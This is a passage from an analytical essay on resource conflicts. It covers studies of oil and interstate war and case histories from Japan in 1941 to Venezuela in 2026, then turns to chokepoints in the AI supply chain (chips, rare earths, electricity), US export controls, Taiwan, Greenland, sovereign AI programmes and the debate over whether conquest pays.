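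Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru between 1879 and 1884. The Atacama desert contained nitrates, which farmers used as fertiliser and armies used in explosives. Demand seems to have been inelastic, because British farmers did not want to switch to other fertilisers when the price rose. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the income from the deposits and in 1872 to regulate the industry together, but the arrangement failed. Chile won the war, and its national revenue rose from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890.

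The example fits the theory only loosely, because the attacker in the model wants to consume the resource more cheaply, while Chile wanted the income from selling it. Britain, which consumed large amounts of nitrate, bought it from whoever held the desert. The case supports the broader claim that neighbours may start to care about a neglected border when the land becomes valuable, but it is a poor test of the argument about elasticity.

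### Oil near the border

A more systematic test needs many pairs of countries, including those that stayed at peace. For such a test, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013), in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, used the location of oilfields. An army can reach and hold a field just across the border more easily than one a thousand kilometres inland. If governments fight to capture oil, they should clash more with neighbours whose oil is near the border. Oil revenue can also cause conflict by paying for weapons, but that effect doesn't depend on where the oil is, so location helps to separate the two.

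Caselli and colleagues combined maps of borders with the locations of oil and gas fields in 114 countries. They studied 606 pairs of countries that share a land border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea. The data begin in 1946, and the main tests run to 2001.

Their measure of conflict, hostility, covers the top two levels of a scale of disputes that runs from 0 to 5. Level 5 is war, meaning sustained combat that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. Level 4 covers uses of force short of war, such as a blockade, clash, attack or occupation of territory. Threats and mobilisations do not count. Almost all the hostility was at level 4, which made up 5.2 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 0.4 per cent for wars.

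When neither neighbour had oil, the estimated risk of hostility was 3.1 per cent a year. When only one had oil and it lay at the border, the risk was 11.6 per cent. The study's coefficients imply that this risk fell to about 6 per cent when the oil was 100 kilometres from the border, and that oil far inland added no risk. When both countries had oil, the risk was 8.6 per cent if one country's oil was at the border and the other's was far away, and 4.1 per cent if both had oil at the same middling distance. Caselli and colleagues expected this pattern, because a country with oil to lose should be more cautious, but only the distance of the nearer field made a clear statistical difference.

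They adjusted for land area, population, income, military strength, democracy, trade, alliances, civil wars, membership of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and years since the pair last fought. They also compared each country's relations with its different neighbours, so a generally aggressive country would not distort the result. Rulers might have drawn borders around known oil, but the pattern also held for borders older than the first oil discovery, for winding borders that probably follow rivers or mountain ridges, and for oil measured from a neighbour's coast.

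The result is weaker in the strictest test, which follows the same two neighbours before and after a discovery or a border change. Most estimates kept their direction but lost statistical significance. Caselli and colleagues say such changes are too rare in their data to give a precise answer. That may be right, but the main finding then relies on comparisons between different pairs of neighbours, which may differ in ways the controls miss. The estimates for full-scale war are also imprecise because there were so few wars. When one country had oil at the border, the yearly risk of war was 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for an average pair.

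### A century of conflicts with few oil wars

Two armies can clash near an oilfield without fighting over the oil. In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding (2020) therefore examined what leaders were trying to gain in a century of conflicts between states. She found no "classic oil wars", meaning severe conflicts that countries fight to obtain oil.

She did find smaller conflicts over oil. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the book's concluding chapter, Meierding counts fewer than twenty "oil spats". In an article for Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, she describes these as brief, mild and mostly nonfatal. A few countries, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War, launched what she calls "oil campaigns", attacks on oil-producing regions during wars that had begun for other reasons. She classes only Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as an "oil gambit", a desperate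 attempt by a government to save itself by seizing a neighbour's oil. Even in these cases, oil was never the leaders' only motive.

Meierding (2026) argues in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* that oil wars are rare because countries seldom gain from seizing oil. Fighting can destroy wells, pipelines and refineries. Local people may resist the occupiers or sabotage the industry. Other states may respond with sanctions or military force. Oil companies may refuse to invest large sums in a place where nobody knows who will be in charge in ten years. In terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, these problems greatly reduce the share of the oil that an attacker can expect to capture and use, and if that share is small enough, the result is peace. The rarity of oil wars is therefore compatible with the model, but it suggests that inelastic demand is far from enough to cause one.

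The history of oil prices also counts against a simple link between scarcity and war. According to Meierding, states avoided classic oil wars both when oil was below 10 dollars a barrel and when it was above 145. She also cites Aaron Wolf's finding that states fought no wars and only seven skirmishes over water between 1918 and 1994. Gold, spices, salt and iron did inspire conquest in earlier centuries, but she argues that oil became valuable enough to fight over only around 1912, by which time nationalism had made foreign territory harder to rule and norms against conquest had begun to spread.

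Some famous examples of resource wars are doubtful. Acemoglu and colleagues and Caselli and colleagues both mention the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935, in which Paraguay took from Bolivia a region wrongly believed to contain oil. Meierding found that several groups promoted the claim that the war was about oil because it was useful to them, and that many of these people knew it was false. The American senator Huey Long used it to attack Standard Oil, the two governments used it to win foreign support, and the Bolivian opposition used it against the country's president.

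Her method has a weakness too, because it depends on working out why leaders acted, and leaders who want a neighbour's oil have good reason to give a more respectable explanation. Wars also usually have several motives, so a researcher who requires oil to be the main one will find fewer oil wars than one who asks whether oil made a war more likely.

### How far the findings agree

In 2011, the political scientists Indra de Soysa, Erik Gartzke and Tove Grete Lie reached a conclusion close to Meierding's. They found no evidence that states attack oil exporters more often than they attack other countries. According to Caselli and colleagues, they pointed out that powerful importers often protect the exporters. They also found that exporters were more likely to start disputes with countries that had no oil. Caselli and colleagues found the opposite when they looked only at neighbours and used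 more controls, which suggests that neither result is very secure.

The claim that exporters are not attacked more often is easier to reconcile with Caselli and colleagues' study of oilfield distances. They found no extra risk when oil is far from any border, as it is in many exporting countries. Averaging over all exporters can therefore hide an effect that exists only near borders.

Meierding's findings are also partly compatible with the distance study, because most of the hostility in the study fell well short of war, and she accepts that states sometimes skirmish over oil. But the study found hostility in 5.7 per cent of nearly 20,000 yearly observations, or more than 1,000. If oil at the border really almost quadruples the risk, it should have contributed to many more clashes than the twenty or so that Meierding counts. Oil may make border disputes more tense without being what either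 side is trying to take, and some of the statistical effect may come from other differences between neighbours.

Newer evidence suggests that oil worsens disputes more than it creates them. In *Claimability in International Relations*, Kikuta (2026) used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Companies choose where to drill, but once they have drilled a given number of wells, finding a giant field is largely luck, so Kikuta could compare lucky and unlucky places almost as in an experiment. Across all locations, discoveries had no significant effect on military conflict. But they raised its likelihood by 11.69 percentage points where more than one state could make a claim that international norms would recognise, such as one based on ethnic ties or rights over the surrounding sea. Kikuta counts threats and displays of force as conflict, so these are not mainly wars.

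The effect lasted for decades. Discoveries in these disputable areas increased the military strength of the states involved, but not their fuel production or government revenue. Kikuta thinks pride played a part as well as money, particularly in the dispute between China and Japan over gas fields in the East China Sea. This fits Altman and Lee's earlier finding that material value explains little about which territorial disputes escalate.

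The studies suggest that oil can make a disputed border more dangerous, but that it very rarely leads a government to invade territory it would otherwise have left alone. The evidence is much better for small clashes than for wars, which are too few for reliable statistics. To understand wars, it is more useful to look at what leaders decided and why.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

The theories so far assume that an importer can buy oil if it is willing to pay, but Japan lost that option in 1941. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, whose government opposed the war. In July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which brought them closer to the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets on 26 July, and within days American officials had effectively stopped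 all oil sales to Japan. Britain and the Dutch imposed similar measures.

Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito at the end of July 1941 that Japan's oil would last two years, or eighteen months if there was a war. He could not promise victory, but he thought Japan's chances would only get worse. Every month of waiting used up fuel, and the United States was building warships so much faster that Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944.

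This is the reasoning behind a preventive war, and Fearon's model shows why an agreement is difficult. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of winning now but will have only a 0.2 chance in two years, and each side's losses from war would equal 0.1 of the disputed resource's value. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to A. In two years, B will concede no more than 0.3, because it could get 0.7 by fighting. B can promise today to concede more later, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. A does better to attack now unless B hands over enough now to make up for the expected loss.

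The two governments looked for a deal. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States supplied it with oil again. In its reply of 26 November, the United States called for Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and from China. Japanese army leaders had refused for months to give up what they had won in more than four years of fighting. The Americans also feared that Japan would use the oil for further conquests, and the Japanese feared that the United States could stop the oil again whenever it wanted another concession.

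Japan's leaders approved the war on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines and British Malaya a week later. They believed the United States would probably fight if they seized the Indies, so they tried to cripple its fleet first. They hoped that after a series of quick defeats the Americans would accept Japan's new empire as a fait accompli. Japan captured the oilfields in early 1942. The Dutch had wrecked many installations, and Japanese engineers repaired much of the damage, but American submarines sank so many tankers that hardly any oil was reaching Japan by 1945.

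Meierding classifies the seizure of the Indies as an oil campaign because Japan was already fighting for dominance in Asia, and that ambition had created its need for so much oil. This seems right about the origins of the conflict, but it explains less about why Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, when its leaders doubted they could win a long war. Roosevelt's government had hoped that economic pressure would restrain Japan, but the embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline and made waiting look more dangerous than fighting. The circumstances were unusual. Japan had limited reserves of a fuel its forces could not operate without, and a weakly defended source was within reach. How well the embargo compares with present controls on AI chips depends on whether similar conditions hold.

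### Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990

Iraq had plenty of oil in 1990, but it was short of money. Its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 had left it with foreign debts of roughly 80 billion dollars, some of them to Kuwait. Oil prices then fell by about a quarter in the first half of 1990, and Iraqi officials estimated that each one-dollar drop in the price of a barrel cost their country 1 billion dollars a year. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, accused Kuwait of pushing the price down by exceeding its OPEC quota, and of taking Iraqi oil from the Rumaila field, which extends under the border.

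Iraq demanded money, debt relief and lower Kuwaiti oil production, and moved troops to the border. Kuwait agreed in late July to respect its quota, though it had exceeded its quota before. Further talks failed on 1 August, and Iraq invaded the next day. Iraq occupied Kuwait within about two days and soon announced that it had annexed the country. Together, the two countries had around a fifth of the world's proven oil reserves.

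Iraq exported oil and was suffering from an oversupply of it, so neither scarcity nor a high price can explain its invasion of Kuwait. The importer in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, attacks to avoid a growing bill. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding argues that an oil gambit requires an unusual combination of circumstances. The government must believe that its existence is threatened and that foreign oil could save it. It must also have a neighbour with oil that it can defeat, and have run out of other ways to raise money. In her view, Saddam was convinced that the United States meant to overthrow him, and the American military presence in the Gulf strengthened that belief.

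A bargain should still have been possible, since debt relief and lower production would have been far better for Kuwait than losing the whole country. Bargaining probably failed partly because Kuwait's rulers, like many other governments, thought Saddam was bluffing to get more money. They may also have feared that paying him once would invite more demands, since he could not credibly promise to stop. Kuwait also had no credible way to promise that it would keep to its quota after the Iraqi troops had left the border.

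Iraq faced the retaliation that Meierding describes. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within four days, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out in February 1991. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they retreated. Oil also mattered to the coalition, which did not want Saddam to control so much of the world's supply. Meierding accepts that states may fight for that reason, but she does not count the coalition's campaign as a classic oil war because the coalition was not trying to take the oil for itself.

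Classic oil wars are rare even if this invasion counts as one, since that would raise the total only from zero to one in about a century. Some readers will find her categories too generous and think it should count, because it seems natural to say that a government that invades its neighbour for oil revenue fought a war for oil, even if it was also afraid of being overthrown.

### Venezuela in 2026

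In early January 2026, US special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. The operation is a harder test of the claim that costs deter governments from seizing oil. An American naval quarantine had already stopped most of Venezuela's oil exports for three weeks, according to *A Credible Path to Political Stability Is Indispensable*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. President Donald Trump said that the United States would "take back the oil" and that American companies would invest billions of dollars in Venezuela.

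Within days of the raid, Meierding argued that the administration had limited most of the usual difficulties. The strikes did not damage the oil industry, American forces stayed offshore, and no other country was both able and willing to punish the United States. But she thought the administration had overlooked the problem of investment. Venezuela was producing less than 1 million barrels a day, down from more than 3 million twenty years earlier, and restoring the old level would cost an estimated $100 billion over a decade.

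The raid did not annex any land, and the administration had other aims, such as removing Maduro and pushing rival powers out of the region. Meierding suspected that the raid would prove an exception. But she acknowledged a problem for her theory, which assumes that leaders know the costs of taking a country's oil and give them due weight. Trump said that American oil companies badly wanted to go into Venezuela, but before the raid, Exxon Mobil's chief executive had pointed out that the country had already expropriated his company twice.

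## Chips, electricity and minerals that AI depends on

A country that quarrels with one oil exporter can usually buy from another, but some goods that AI depends on come from only one country, or even one company. Analysts call a step in a supply chain a chokepoint when so few countries control it that they can cut others off. The supply chain for AI, from mines to working systems, has several chokepoints, and rival governments control different ones. In *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, Kumar (2026) describes chips in terms that might once have applied to oil, but so far governments have fought over them with licences, subsidies and tariffs.

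### From ore to data centre

AI hardware contains only small amounts of some critical minerals, but they can be very hard to replace. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into the magnets that move parts inside chipmaking machines and hard drives. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China mined about 60 per cent of the world's supply in 2024 and refined 91 per cent. The ores are fairly common, but the metals in them are so chemically alike that separating them takes hundreds of rounds of treatment with acids and solvents, and few countries outside China kept the plants or the engineers to do it. China also produces about 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, which goes into some communications and power chips. The United States has a chokepoint in raw materials too, since mines around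 Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply most of the quartz pure enough to hold molten silicon.

Chip factories print circuits with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss focus it. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in California, which gives the United States some influence over where the machines go. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing a layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

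The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and reported 107.6 billion dollars of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It owns no chip factories, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its main processors. The Mint opinion article *India must increase investment in research and development* puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips at nearly 90 per cent. That share depends on which chips count as advanced, and it should fall as TSMC expands in Arizona. Almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processors comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

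Most of the finished chips seem to go to American data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, though those machines made up only a tenth to a fifth of the world total.

Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. The United States accounted for 45 per cent of that consumption and China for 25 per cent. The IEA expected the total to more than double by 2030. Electricity is less of a chokepoint than chips because most countries generate their own, but a shortage can still slow a country's AI development. American developers may wait years for grid connections, large transformers and gas turbines. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster. This partly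 makes up for its shortage of advanced chips, because it can power larger numbers of less efficient ones.

### How a chokepoint becomes a weapon

In a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how countries use such positions against others. Withholding goods can do more harm than their price suggests. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. But suppose a carmaker needs $20 of one metal to finish a $30,000 car. If the supplier stops selling the metal, it loses $20 and the carmaker cannot sell the car.

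The threat works only until the carmaker finds another source or redesigns the motor. Cutting off supply raises prices, which makes new mines and substitutes more profitable, and it persuades other governments to subsidise them. A government that controls a chokepoint therefore has good reason to use it sparingly. But if its rivals are already building replacements, it may want to use the chokepoint before those replacements are ready.

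Governments also need a way to control goods that companies make or resell abroad. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC therefore has to follow American export rules even for chips it makes in Taiwan.

### American controls on AI chips

An export control is a legal limit on selling specified goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones, and it normally refused them. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

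American policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing for AI chips to most of the world. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. In April, Donald Trump's administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an even weaker chip. In May it announced that it would not enforce the framework, and in August it allowed H20 sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

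BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules further in January. Officials used to refuse applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, by default, but now they judge each one separately. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and it can send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must also test the chips before they are exported to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on them. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

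The new policy has not increased Nvidia's sales much. Nvidia's November 2026 forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). American refusals are probably not the only reason, since Chinese regulators told companies in 2025 to stop ordering some of Nvidia's chips.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, while data centres in the region sold computing power to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS had forbidden exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but had not said whether the ban covered renting.

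The Trump administration closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

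Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit can apply to chips already in use if their owner later starts renting them to a Chinese company. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for most AI chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on.

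The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power fell outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, and a challenger could cite that support as evidence that BIS lacked the authority.

Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From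 Indirect Access* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* reports that Taiwan plans to make unauthorised exports of AI chips and servers to China a crime.

### Arguments for and against the chip controls

The case for the controls rests mainly on the quantity of compute, because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

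Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now have to make Huawei's chips and software work, which helps Huawei improve them. Nvidia also loses revenue it could have spent on research. Supporters doubt that unrestricted sales would have prevented this, because China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022. They consider the limits on chipmaking machines especially important, since Huawei cannot make many advanced chips without better equipment, however many customers it has.

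Shortages can also encourage efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the weakened H800 chips, far fewer than leading American developers were thought to use. The controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a strong model, but DeepSeek's engineers could presumably have done even more with better chips.

There is fairly good evidence that the controls reduced the number of advanced chips in China, but much weaker evidence about their effect on Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. American governments also kept changing the rules and largely allowed chip rental for years, so we can learn little from the record about what consistent controls would achieve. The controls gave China more time to respond than the 1941 oil embargo gave Japan, because a chip keeps working after its supplier stops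 selling. Chinese retaliation has been a more immediate problem.

### Chinese controls on rare earths

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Many observers saw this as retaliation for Biden's tighter chip rules, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. The seven included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures, and yttrium, which protects equipment in chip factories.

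China's magnet exports fell by about three-quarters within two months. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, and some European suppliers stopped production lines. The price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled. Chinese officials caused this disruption by approving licences slowly, without needing to refuse many.

The dispute grew in the autumn. At the end of September, BIS (2025) extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over products made abroad, copying the American method of controlling foreign-made chips. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of a product's value. Officials would review applications individually if they involved advanced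 chips or AI with possible military uses.

Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October and they agreed a truce. For a year, China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its new ownership rule, which it had justified on grounds of national security. This is the clearest sign that China's control over minerals gives it leverage, though the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs, so the minerals may not fully explain the US concession.

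On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licences China introduced in April 2025 are still compulsory. China has also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but VOA notes that it still forbids sales to the American military. Because the extensions are short, China can again threaten a cut-off within weeks. Deliveries had not fully recovered even during the truce. The two governments were still working on American concerns about shortages after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Greek technology site Infocom (2026).

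Buyers have found some ways around the controls. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply after the December 2024 ban, which suggests traders were sending Chinese metal through third countries. The Australian company Lynas began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025. That July, the US Defense Department agreed to invest 400 million dollars in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. The department also guaranteed the company at least 110 dollars a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. If the market price fell to 60 dollars, the government would pay the other 50. Without such a guarantee, Chinese producers could flood the market and bankrupt a new competitor.

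Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supplies will take a long time. China held back rare earths during a dispute over islands in 2010, when Japan bought about 90 per cent of its supply from China. Japan invested in Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned some products, and its dependence fell to roughly 60 per cent over the following decade.

### Taiwan's chip plants

China's territorial claim to Taiwan, an essential supplier of AI chips, is much older than the island's chip industry. The People's Republic has claimed Taiwan since 1949, when the defeated Nationalist government fled there after the Chinese civil war. Chinese forces shelled islands under Taiwanese control in 1954 and 1958, decades before the chipmaker TSMC was founded in 1987, and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. Xi Jinping presents unification as part of China's national revival, and there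 is no sign that he would drop the claim if the chip factories moved elsewhere.

Many Taiwanese hope that the factories at least make an attack less likely, an idea known as the silicon shield. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a wider Taiwanese effort to deter Beijing with technology, from chips to drone swarms. A war would interrupt chip supplies to the whole world, including China, which would give the United States another reason to defend the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 trillion dollars, or a tenth of world output. Losses that heavy would widen the bargaining range, meaning the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

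Others worry that the factories invite an attack. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese research institute with government links, said that China should seize TSMC if Western countries imposed sanctions like those on Russia. China might also gain from stopping production, if American AI companies depended on TSMC much more than Chinese ones did. American export controls make this more plausible, because China would lose less from a halt in production of the best chips if it already couldn't buy them. But it would still suffer, because it buys large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips.

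Capturing TSMC's factories would probably not give China a working chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers of materials, chemicals, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML's engineers maintain the EUV machines, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable them remotely. An occupier could hardly repair these machines without ASML, whereas Japan was able to repair the oil installations it captured in 1942. Many of TSMC's own engineers might also flee or refuse to work. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy, so a blockade could shut down the factories before any soldiers reached them.

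For that reason, a war to take the chips makes little sense. The silicon shield is more plausible, but its strength depends on how much economic damage Beijing would accept for an old political goal. Russia accepted severe sanctions when it invaded Ukraine. The shield may also be weakening. TSMC is investing 265 billion dollars in American factories, according to Asianet Newsable, and the United States would lose less from a shutdown of Taiwan's factories if it made more chips at home.

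Americans disagree about whether their dependence on TSMC is good for them. Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that if Americans cannot do without TSMC, their government might enter a war with a nuclear power that it would otherwise avoid. But the same dependence might convince Beijing that the United States would fight, which could prevent the war.

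### The American demand for Greenland

Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, has rare earths and few inhabitants, so it may look like an obvious target for a country short of minerals. American officials have given inconsistent reasons for wanting it. In December 2024 Trump called American ownership an absolute necessity for national security, and a few weeks later he refused to rule out using force. His incoming national security adviser, Mike Waltz, said in January 2025 that the issue was about critical minerals and natural resources. But in December 2025 Trump told reporters that the United States needed Greenland for national security, not minerals.

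In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland. He then ruled out force in a speech at Davos and withdrew the tariff threat after announcing the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary general. He told an interviewer that the deal would involve mineral rights as well as missile defence. Some official statements cite minerals, usually as a lesser reason than military security, but none gave AI as a reason for wanting the island.

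Minerals are a weak reason for the United States to annex Greenland, though officials may be understating their interest in them. The US Geological Survey estimates Greenland's rare-earth reserves at 1.5 million tonnes, compared with 1.9 million in the United States and 44 million in China. Greenland has no working rare-earth mine and few roads, and companies would still have to refine the ore, which is the stage China controls most. American firms can already apply to Greenland's government for mining licences, and a 1951 treaty lets the United States keep a military base there. The United States could probably get more rare earths sooner by paying for refineries than by annexing Greenland.

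### Sovereign AI

Countries without a leading AI laboratory could lose access to chips and models because of decisions by the US or Chinese government. Many of their governments are trying to own some of the computing power and models their countries use, an aim known as sovereign AI.

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about 1.25 billion dollars. That is slightly more than Nvidia's average daily data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The largest share of the budget pays for computing power, and by late 2025 the programme offered researchers and start-ups cheap access to about 38,000 chips. The government also chose companies to build Indian models, including Sarvam, which in February 2026 presented models it had trained from scratch for Indian languages.

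South Korea set aside about 530 billion won, or almost 400 million dollars, for a competition to build a national AI model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. It selected five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some at each stage. In January 2026 the government dropped the internet company Naver's team because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

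A country that holds a model's weights and runs it on its own machines can keep using it if a foreign company withdraws its service. It can also keep sensitive data at home and train the model in languages that foreign developers neglect. But the Indian and South Korean programmes both rely largely on Nvidia processors, which depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. South Korea is in a stronger position than India because the world needs its memory chips, and it could withhold them in response to restrictions. The framework that BIS published in January 2025 but never enforced would have capped India's imports of advanced chips. If the United States imposed such a limit now, India could keep using the chips it has, but it would struggle to replace them or to train much larger models.

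## Whether advanced AI would make land and raw materials worth more

Governments now compete for chips, electricity and minerals while people still do most of the work. If AI and robots took over that work, labour would become cheap, and land, energy and ore might become the main things worth owning. Nobody has observed such an economy, so this part of the subject is theory, based on economic models and on the history of occupations in which armies needed the labour of the people they ruled.

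### The debate on whether conquest pays

Before the First World War, many Europeans assumed that Germany's growing industry would push it to seize territory and trade from Britain. In *The Great Illusion*, the journalist Norman Angell (1909) argued that a conqueror could no longer get rich this way, because modern wealth depends on credit and contracts. If the invader confiscates property, lenders and traders lose confidence, and the collapse spreads to the invader's own banks and merchants. The wealth stays with its existing owners if the invader respects their property. When Germany annexed Alsace from France in 1871, no individual German gained any Alsatian property. Angell thought that annexing a province did no more for a nation's people than annexing the nearby county of Hertford would do for Londoners. He also noted that Belgium's 3 per cent bonds traded at 96 and Germany's at 82,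 although Belgium had far less military power.

Angell claimed that even the winner of a war would gain nothing from it, not that war had become impossible. His argument has a gap, because a conqueror can leave property alone and still tax it. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, thought that Angell had weakened a good case by overstating it. Jones wrote that conquest could bring some economic gain, but that a country could expect to gain considerably less than the war would cost.

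Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined what occupiers took in cases including the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless invader could exploit an industrial society effectively. City-dwellers depend on wages, food deliveries and electricity, all of which the occupier controls, and an industrial country already has tax offices, railways and police that the occupier can use. From 1940 Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for occupying it, far more than the occupation cost. According to *Vassals can be good for you*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, West Europeans each contributed far more to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did, partly because their economies were more productive. Liberman valued a conquered industrial country at half as much as a committed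 ally, which he considered a conservative estimate.

Workers could resist, but usually not for long. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government paid the strikers. It printed the money to do so, which made already severe inflation much worse, and gave up after about eight months. The mine owners then agreed to deliver coal.

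Liberman and Jones could both be right, because Liberman's evidence is mainly about what an occupier can extract after winning rather than whether the war was worth fighting. Germany's conquests also helped create the coalition that destroyed its government.

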